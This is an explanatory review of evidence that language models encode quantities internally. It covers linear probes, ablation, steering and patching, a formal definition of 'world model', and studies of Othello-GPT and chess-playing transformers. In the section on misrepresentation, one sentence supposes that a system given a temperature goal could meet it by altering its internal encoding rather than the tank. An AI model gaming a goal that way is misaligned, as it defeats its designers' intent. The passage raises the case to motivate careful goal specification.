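# Evidence that language models encode physical quantities internally

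## What it means for a model to encode a quantity

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It receives no direct measurements of place, temperature or time. But in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Meta's Llama-2 models and computed latitude and longitude from the numbers inside the network. Their simple formula also worked for places they had not used to fit it. Other researchers have recovered the positions of pieces on a game board from networks trained only on lists of moves.

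When a researcher's formula recovers a physical quantity from a network's internal activations, the result can be interpreted in several ways. The network may encode the quantity itself, or the formula may calculate it from cruder information. The network may or may not use the quantity. An encoding that works well for one kind of prompt may also be too imprecise to use in specifying a goal about the quantity. This matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, because a goal about the physical world has to refer to something in the system's own model of that world. Specifying such a goal when that model may later change in unforeseen ways is called ontology identification.

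### Activations and the residual stream

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token starts out as a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in its input. In the Llama-2 models, each activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers.

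A transformer layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

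Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP term comes from a multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer that transforms each position separately. Its input is $h'_\ell$, the stream with the attention term added.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. A researcher can therefore look for a quantity at a single point in the stream. But the token's starting vector also stays in the sum, so part of what the researcher finds there may have been in that vector before any layer ran.

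Researchers look for directions in the residual stream because no individual entry has a special role. A direction is a set of weights, one per entry, and the weighted sum of an activation's entries measures how far the activation extends along that direction.

### Probes

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a known quantity from activations. To probe for latitude and longitude, Gurnee and Tegmark saved the residual stream at the last token of each place name, one layer at a time. The saved activations form a matrix $A$ with one row per place, and the true coordinates form a matrix $Y$. Ridge regression then finds the weights $\hat W$ that minimise prediction error plus a penalty on large weights:

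$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $I$ is the identity matrix. At $\lambda = 0$ the method reduces to ordinary least squares. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each candidate value by how well it predicts each training place from a fit to all the others.

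With thousands of weights per coordinate, a probe can memorise a good part of its training set. The score that counts therefore comes from held-out items, which played no part in the fitting. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the mean. R² is the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for one that does worse. For places around the world and the largest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark obtained 0.911.

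A quantity is decodable when a probe can predict it from the model's activations for held-out items. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If this second probe does nearly as well, the original score may reflect the probe's capacity more than the content of the activations.

### Interventions

Decoding a quantity with a probe doesn't change the network's computation. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the network's activations during a run and observe the output. They do this in three main ways.

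Ablation removes something. The researcher sets a neuron to zero, or subtracts from the activation $h$ everything that lies along a direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If removing part of a network's activations lowers its performance, the network depended on something in that part. If performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information along another path.

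Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activation. If the direction encodes a year, adding a positive multiple should move the model's answers to later years, and adding a negative multiple should move them to earlier ones. A large enough change in any direction disturbs the output, so a fair test compares the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

Patching copies an activation, or one component of it, from a second run of the network on a different input. To test a direction $v$ of length one, the researcher gives the base activation the value along $v$ that the source activation has:

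$$\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

Patching has two advantages over making a freely chosen change to the activations. The copied value is one the network actually produces for some input, and the researcher can use the true quantity for the source input to work out what the new output should be.

An encoding is causally used when changing it, and little else, changes the output in the way the encoded quantity implies.

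### A network that ignores what a probe can read

Suppose that the activation for the name of a place north of the equator holds just two numbers: the latitude divided by ten, and a flag that is 1 in the tropics and 0 elsewhere. Oslo, at 60 degrees, gives (6.0, 0) and Bangkok, at about 14 degrees, gives (1.4, 1). The rest of the network answers questions about climate, and it uses only the flag to do so.

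A probe with weights 10 and 0 recovers latitude perfectly (R² = 1). Changing Oslo's first number to 1.4 lowers the probe's prediction from 60 degrees to 14 but doesn't change the network's answer. Changing the flag instead flips the answer, but the probe still predicts 60 degrees because it gives the flag a weight of 0.

An intervention on the same network can mislead. If a researcher patches Bangkok's whole activation into the run for Oslo, the answer flips, but only because the patch carries the flag along with the latitude. If the first number is removed, the network holds only the yes-or-no flag. With places spread evenly between the equator and 70 degrees north, a probe can still reach an R² of about 0.67 for latitude by using the flag to predict the average latitude of each group. Steering along that probe's direction changes the climate answers, even though the network doesn't encode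 latitude. The researcher can discover this only by checking whether a move from 60 degrees to 40 has any effect. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the same worry about countries, noting that if a model encoded only which country a place is in, a probe could add up those features, weighted by each country's latitude, and put every place at the centre of its country.

Real networks do carry information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe could still distinguish past from present with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and was about as accurate on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random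 vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 60–63%.

A failed intervention can also be the probe's fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out what the ridge penalty does to each of the independent directions along which activations vary (their principal components). The weight that the probe puts on such a direction is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

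where cov is the covariance of the activations along it with the target, $\sigma^2$ is their variance along it, and $n$ is the number of samples. Without the penalty, a direction along which activations hardly vary gets a very large weight as soon as it has a trace of accidental correlation with the target. The probe then points mostly along directions that do nothing in the network.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". They copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's activations into another's, then measured the squared error between the decade the model predicted and the source person's decade. With the least-squares probe the error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A ridge probe for the same quantity at the same layer reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the outcome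 of the patch reduced it to 6.4. The least-squares probe fitted the data best but did worse than the ridge probe on held-out names, which would have been a warning. In a small transformer they also studied, however, the least-squares probe decoded better than ridge even on held-out data, and editing along it still had virtually no effect. Ridge is only a partial remedy, since an error of 7.1 is still far from zero, and Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its effect under intervention, which takes more work than the usual cross-validation.

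*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six sizes of the Pythia language models at eight points in training each. A probe could read the target variables almost perfectly from the earliest of those points, but in 43 of the 48 cases steering along the probe's direction had no effect distinguishable from that of random directions. The variables came from artificial question-answering tasks and were not physical quantities. Xun also tried only one simple intervention at a single layer, so the finding counts against the probe's direction more than against the possibility of steering. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied a probe for truthfulness. Ablating components that the probe shared with the model's own computation flipped up to 27% of outputs, against 6% for components that mattered only to the probe. Older studies also disagree. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov,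 2021) reviews some that found probes identify information the model uses and others that found they do not always do so.

### Four claims

"The model encodes latitude" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. The four claims that matter here are given below, from weakest to strongest.

1. The quantity is decodable. A probe predicts it from activations for items outside the probe's training set.
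2. The network encodes the quantity beyond what the input gives away. The probe does clearly better than the floor, meaning the score reachable from a simple description of the input, such as static embeddings (one fixed vector per word, learned from the words that occur near it).
3. The network causally uses the encoding. Changing it, and little else, changes the output as the quantity implies.
4. The encoding is stable and faithful enough to fix what a goal refers to. It persists across prompts, tasks and further training, and it follows the quantity itself, even where things that usually accompany the quantity come apart from it.

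The order reflects how much each claim would establish, but a later claim doesn't always depend on the earlier ones. For example, if a prompt states a temperature in digits, the input already contains the exact quantity, and the network may well use it.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) drew a similar scale from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. They say researchers use "representation" for internal states that carry information, states that hold useful information in a usable format, or states that the system actually uses. They place linear decoding at the middle level because it shows that the information is in a form the system could use. They too deny that the levels nest neatly, and they think each suits different research.

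Their scale adds the idea of misrepresentation to the discussion of faithfulness. A person who puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of an object, although their visual system carries as much information about its position as before. Statistical dependence alone can't show that this state is wrong. We also have to know what the state is for and how the rest of the system uses it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes the possibility of misrepresentation among its criteria for representation, along with information and use. Goals also require a distinction between a quantity and its encoding. If a system's goal is to keep a tank at 20 degrees, the tank being at 20 degrees must be different from the system encoding its temperature as 20 degrees. Otherwise, the system could meet the goal by altering the encoding.

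### A definition of "world model"

Researchers often describe encodings of this kind as parts of a "world model", but they use the term loosely. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, deliberately use a less demanding definition, which concerns the encoding of a state and leaves the effects of actions to later work.

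It has the following parts. There is a world $W$, and an observation process $\alpha$ that turns it into input data $X$. The network computes intermediate activations $Z$ from the input by a function $f_1$, and its output $Y$ from those activations by a function $f_2$. A world model is then a simplified picture $M$ of the world that one can reach by two routes: directly from the world, by a function $\varphi$, or from the activations, by a function $g$. Both routes must give the same result:

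$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

For place names, $W$ is the Earth and everything people have written about it, $X$ is text, $M$ is the plane of latitudes and longitudes, $\varphi$ maps a place to its true coordinates, and $g$ is the probe. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must belong to classes of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear functions for $g$. Without that restriction any network would qualify, because a complicated enough $g$ could compute the coordinates itself. In practice the equality only needs to hold approximately. Li and colleagues point out that a network may combine a partial world model with rules of thumb.

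The bare definition amounts to decodability, and trivial cases can still satisfy it. Li and colleagues therefore add conditions.

- A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function obtains $M$ straight from the input.
- It is "emergent" only if no simple function obtains $M$ from the output. A network whose task is to name the sentiment of a text will naturally have sentiment inside it.
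- It is "causal" if $M$ determines some aspect of the output that varies, and "causally complete" if it determines the whole output.

The first condition corresponds to encoding beyond the input, and it is harder to meet than it seems. Li and colleagues give an example from the mathematics of physical systems. Suppose a system's state has $n$ dimensions and a network receives a single measured number at each step. By a theorem of Floris Takens, a window of $2n+1$ successive measurements generally already contains a smoothly deformed copy of the full state, so finding that state inside the network would not by itself show that the network had computed it. They make the same point about geography. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map, so they hold that more work is needed before anyone can call the places and dates found by Gurnee and Tegmark a learned world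 model.

The network with the tropical flag has a world model of latitude by the bare definition but fails the causal condition. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which one part of $Z$ contains the world model and $f_2$ uses only the other part. Their positive example is a network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the writer's sentiment. The researchers who discovered the neuron could make the network write negative or positive reviews by fixing the neuron's value. The neuron is causal but far from complete, since sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

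The part of the definition closest to the claim about goals, though not a direct match, is the "local" world model, which holds only for some subset of situations. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also compare the residual stream to scratch paper that many layers read from and write to, so changing a world model may require edits at several layers even when it can be read from one.

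These conditions are easiest to check when $W$ is simple enough to write down in full. The Earth is too complex for that, but the complete state of a board game is just a list of squares and what is on each.

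## Reading and changing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello is useful here, though it isn't a physical system, because researchers can know the exact state of the game. A short program can work out what is on every square after any list of moves, and which moves would become legal if one disc were different. Researchers can therefore grade a probe without error and predict what an intervention should do.

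In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. They wanted to test whether a network that learns to continue sequences only collects statistical regularities or also forms an internal representation of the process that produces the sequences. Three of them later wrote the definition of a world model described above.

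### The game and the network

The game starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board, two black and two white, with each colour on its own diagonal. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips all the enclosed discs to that colour. A player who has no legal move passes.

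Each square has a letter for its row and a number for its column. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can answer at E6, which encloses the black disc on E5 between E6 and E4 and turns it white. The network's input for these two moves is only "C5, E6".

The input therefore shows which squares are occupied, but not the colour of any disc. To find the colour of the disc on E5, one has to know who placed it and every time it has been flipped since. Each flip depended on the colours of the other discs in the line at the time, which depended on earlier flips. A programmer would update the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers can't carry out up to 60 updates one after another. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World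 Representation* that it has to compute the board for every point in the game in parallel.

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each of its activations has 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that it has 25.3 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is free at the start. The tokens' starting vectors were random, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. The model was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Random play has no strategy to learn, so the best possible prediction spreads its probability over the legal moves.

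Li and colleagues tested the network at every step of games that were not in its training data. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. A second copy, trained on about 140,000 games between human players, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check whether the network had memorised games, they trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that opened with C5. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%. Some board positions in the test could also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves, and these sequences of moves were not in its training data.

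### Probing for black and white

A network could reach this accuracy without representing the board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. They used a linear probe and a nonlinear one, which has a hidden layer of its own:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns three scores into probabilities. The error rates below are percentages for the best layer in each case.

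| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on human games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe's error rate of 20.4% was hardly better than that of a probe that found every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc at random. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so such a probe would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares.

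The nonlinear probe recovered nearly the whole board. But a probe with a hidden layer can do some computing of its own, so its success might have come more from the probe than from the network. The results for the untrained network count against this. Its activations also carry information about which moves have occurred, yet the nonlinear probe recovered almost no more of the board from them than the linear probe did. Training had evidently made the board much easier to recover from the activations. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

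### Editing the board

To find out whether the network used this representation, Li and colleagues changed it during a run. They chose a square, such as a white disc to turn black, and adjusted the activation until the probe reported the altered board $B'$. The method is the one normally used to train a probe, with the roles reversed. The probe's weights stay fixed and the activation changes:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

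The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The network still receives the same list of moves.

A single edit was not enough, because later layers also take in information from earlier points in the game, where the activations still reflect the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, but after layer 6 the probe's output had returned to the original colour. Repeating the edit at later layers prevented this. They got their best results by editing the activation for the latest move after layer 4 and after each later layer, five edits in all.

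They scored the edits by comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them. These two numbers are always equal, so each illegal move adds two errors to the score.

| Type of altered board (1,000 cases each) | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
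|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Because errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the cases had no error at all.

Editing the network's internal board changed its predictions to the moves that the rules of Othello allow on the altered board. Those moves can be several squares away from the edited disc. This shows that the network's later layers use the board, which decoding could not establish. If they had ignored it, the edit would have left the predictions unchanged or disturbed them in no particular pattern.

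The results on unreachable boards imply that the network's later layers work from the contents of the squares in a fairly general way. An edit to a reachable board might produce an activation that matches some other game, which the network could then continue from memorised patterns. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the network has no such game to continue. The test is limited because each edit changed only one square and left most of the lines on the board ordinary.

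Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell, to find which squares the prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as expected when the moves in the data follow a strategy.

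### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda doubted that the representation was nonlinear, because transformers mostly compute by multiplying activations by matrices, and a later layer can easily read a feature that is stored as a direction. Nanda examined single neurons and found one in layer 5 that seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were swapped. Black plays the odd-numbered moves and White the even ones, so in both cases the neuron seemed to respond when D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player making the move.

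Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on the same network with each square labelled "mine" if its disc belonged to the player about to move, "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, or "empty". The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% with the old black and white labels to 99.6%, above the nonlinear probe's 98.7% with the old labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same in an eight-layer network they trained themselves. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes after each layer, in per cent.

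| Layer | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The opening C5, E6 shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the network stores one number $m$ for each occupied square, +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. White is about to move after C5, and Black after E6.

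| Square | Disc after C5 | $m$ (White to move) | Disc after E6 | $m$ (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black | −1 | black | +1 |
| E4 | white | +1 | white | −1 |
| E5 | black | −1 | white | −1 |

The discs on D4 and E4 keep their colours, but their numbers change sign. White flips the disc on E5, but its number stays the same. To read "black" from $m$, a probe would need a positive weight after one move and a negative weight after the next, so a probe trained on both kinds of position learns nothing useful about colour.

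One might think that the probe could get round this by also reading whose turn it is. Let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign, so colour is the product $m \times t$. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum $am + bt + k$, which we want to be positive for black and negative for white. The two cases in which the disc is black require

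$$a + b + k > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + k > 0,$$

and adding them gives $k > 0$. The two cases in which it is white require

$$a - b + k < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + k < 0,$$

and adding those gives $k < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four.

A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe did this. Nanda also trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move. Both accurately distinguished black pieces from white, and their directions were almost exactly opposite.

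With the right labels, editing also becomes simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the state they wanted, scaled by a constant, to the activation after every layer, instead of optimising the activation against a probe. On the same kind of test as before, this reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. This is striking because discs never leave the board in Othello, and the input still contained the move that placed the erased disc.

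Two later checks support the mine/theirs reading. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board elsewhere in the same activation. It removed the probe's directions after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the level of random guessing among three labels, so there was no second linear copy at that layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the linear black/white probe does worse than a baseline that predicts the board from disc placement and ignores flips, while the mine/theirs probe does far better.

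The variable that a network stores may not be the one that people would name. Someone looking at the board would naturally label the discs black and white, but labelling them as the current player's or the opponent's makes predicting legal moves simpler, because the same rules then apply to both players. The first linear probe's low score was a correct result about black and white, but it was poor evidence about whether the network had a linear representation of the board.

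Nanda and colleagues give the analogy of a network that computes gravitational force, which depends on the square of the distance between two bodies, and has a neuron that holds the squared distance. The encoding is linear in squared distance, but someone looking for distance will call it nonlinear. Such a mismatch can be harder to notice with physical quantities than it was in Othello. If distances are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, a linear probe for distance that can read only the squared distance still reaches an R² of about 0.94. A researcher could easily take that score as proof that the network stores distance itself, and then edit the wrong variable.

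### Squares and colours as separate parts

Linear probes describe the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Nothing in that description records that "mine on D4" and "mine on D5" have something in common, or that D4 and D5 are neighbours. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe that has these parts built in. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each state, together with a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix $B$. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

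$$r_s^\top B f_c$$

The matrix $B$ changes with the position and records which state goes with which square. The vectors for squares and states are the same in every position.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers per square and two per state. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to about the same size by a standard method, accuracy fell to 85%, so redundant directions in the linear probes do not fully explain the saving. Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, but Lee and colleagues searched for suitable edit strengths separately for each test position.

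The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which the network never receives. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are adjacent to it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounts for 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. Some of that could come from the design of the probe or from regularities in Othello positions, since neighbouring squares tend to have related contents. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on real positions with artificial activations, in which every combination of square and state had a random vector. The figure was 24%, and it fell to 3% when they trained the probe on boards with randomly coloured squares. So a good part of the geometry comes from Othello-GPT. They claim only that the network's directions can be broken down into squares and colours, not that the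 network stores the two separately.

### Chess, and other language models

Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which can be generated without limit. Nanda and colleagues' methods at first worked poorly on the version trained on human games, so it was unclear whether the result depended on artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the set of human Othello games was too small, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games instead. The networks received the games one character at a time in standard chess notation. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

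Linear probes that classified each square of a chessboard into 13 states (six kinds of piece for each side, or empty) were right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for probes on an untrained network. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves, as the Othello work had suggested. To test whether the network used the board, he subtracted the probe's direction for a piece the network was about to move from the activations. This edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the illegal moves were mostly attempts to move the missing piece.

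Just stopping the network from moving the piece would produce part of that gain. But the edit also lowered the share of moves that were legal on the original board from 99.9% to 85.4%, because the network now moved other pieces onto the square it treated as vacant. We would expect this if the piece had disappeared from the network's internal board. Chess is in some ways an easier case than Othello, since pieces never change colour.

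The chess networks also encoded the players' skill. A linear probe distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from those by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the average activation in weak players' games from the average in strong players' games and added the difference to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. The game text does not state the players' skill, but the network had learned to infer it because strong and weak players continue differently.

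Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for evidence that does not depend on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, and the error rate for producing two moves in a row was between 2.8% and 6.2%. They then looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to another's. The average similarity after mapping was between 69% and 97% in the pairs they list. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies had provided.

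The similarity is weak evidence that the models track the board, because models that predict the same moves will tend to have similar activations just before the prediction whether or not they track it. The comparison doesn't use the true board or test edits to the activations. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and Bart and Mistral, the pair with the highest similarity, still made illegal moves about a third of the time on random games. The study does show that many different architectures can learn to play legally from lists of moves.

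### Where edits fail

Several of the edits described so far changed activations at many layers, but Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They compared the resulting predictions with those for a game that had actually reached the target board. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits after the last two layers had no effect, even though probes were most accurate there. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show where the model uses a representation.

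Hazineh and colleagues also trained a single-layer network. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from it, but editing the board did not change its moves in the right way. They conclude that the network doesn't use the board it encodes. This is probably right, but the test was bound to be hard to pass because the probe reads the board after the single layer, when only the final step from activation to prediction remains. Li and colleagues similarly explain that late edits fail in the full network because too little computation is left to work out new legal moves.

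Edits at early layers often fail because the network has not finished computing the board, so later layers overwrite the change. In Karvonen's eight-layer chess network, single-layer edits succeeded 7.7% of the time at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the last. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin found a similar pattern with a more drastic edit to a copy of Othello-GPT. He replaced the whole activation with one calculated from the probe to represent the board of a different game. Over about 28,000 trials, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, while the probe was most accurate at layer 6. It is surprising that the edit worked at all, because it discards everything in the activation that the board probe does not capture.

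Edits can also change more than they should. When Baldwin flipped the disc on A1, the probe showed B2 flipped as well, and the network gave a low probability to a move that should have remained legal. The directions for the two squares overlap. Baldwin could not tell whether the network mixes the two squares or whether the probe had learned that one weakly predicts the other. Karvonen saw a similar effect in chess, where deleting one pawn made the other pawns less distinct.

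The overlap is worse for variables that depend closely on the board. Baldwin trained a network on games in which each player favoured one corner, and a probe could identify the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. Much of that information was available from the positions of the discs, since a probe on a network trained without these players reached 93%. Adding the direction for a different corner to the network's activations sometimes changed its top move but never fully reversed the preference, and stronger edits made the predictions incoherent. The edit also disturbed the network's representation of the board.

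A successful edit shows that the network uses its internal board, but it may use other information too. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which a probe could first read all 64 squares correctly with the layer at which the network's predictions first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes predicted legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough. Editing the internal board at this stage still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has several ways of reaching its moves, one of which uses the board.

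## Whether networks learn the rules as well as the state

The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board showed that the network uses an encoding of the current position, but not how it gets from one position to the next. A game or a physical system has a state at each moment and a law by which the state changes, and a network could encode the state well while having only a rough substitute for the law. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello in these terms, as a fixed process that updates the board and a constraint on which moves are legal.

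Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, write a game as three parts:

$$g = (B_0, V, U)$$

Chawla and colleagues made variants of Othello by changing the starting board ($B_0$), the validation rule ($V$) that gives the legal moves for any board, and the update rule ($U$) that gives the new board after a move. In one variant, $B_0$ and $V$ stay the same, but a move flips only the outermost two of the enclosed discs. Many lists of moves are legal in both this variant and standard Othello but lead to different boards, so a network can't work out the board from the moves without applying the right update rule.

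Chawla and colleagues trained a network with the architecture of Othello-GPT on an equal mix of the two games, and its predictions were close to the best possible for both. Probe directions fitted to one game worked almost as well for editing the board in the other. Steering a signal in the middle layers could also change which game's rules the network applied to a list of moves consistent with both. The network therefore has something that functions as $U$, partly separate from its encoding of the board. The experiment doesn't show whether this is a compact rule or a large collection of special cases.

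### Many small rules in Othello-GPT

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) published an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, on the forum LessWrong. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a few squares, though they couldn't rule out that it also has a compact algorithm.

One of these rules applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the next two squares in the column, B4 and C4, are occupied. The network then shifts its encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the new disc has probably flipped a line below it, but the rule also fires in some positions where B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move. In those cases other rules outweigh the mistake, but the network takes more layers to reach the correct board. Lin and colleagues saw the encodings of many squares switch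 back and forth in this way from one layer to the next.

Lin and colleagues found clearer rules for legal moves. Each line of discs that a move could enclose counts as a separate pattern. A corner square has 18 patterns, because a move there can enclose one to six discs in each of three directions. Their total of 1,036 patterns covers all 64 squares, including the four in the centre that are never free. Excluding those four leaves 960.

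Lin and colleagues then looked for neurons that fire when one of a small group of patterns is on the board. They scored the neurons by F1, which is high only if a neuron rarely fires without its patterns and rarely misses them. In layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0), neurons with an F1 above 0.99, each tied to a single move, covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction on the neurons, coverage rose to 90.6%. Ablating pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Ablating them in the last layer raised the associated move's probability by 15%, so those neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues think this is because training on random games teaches the network to give every legal move the same probability. Other neurons respond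 mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves.

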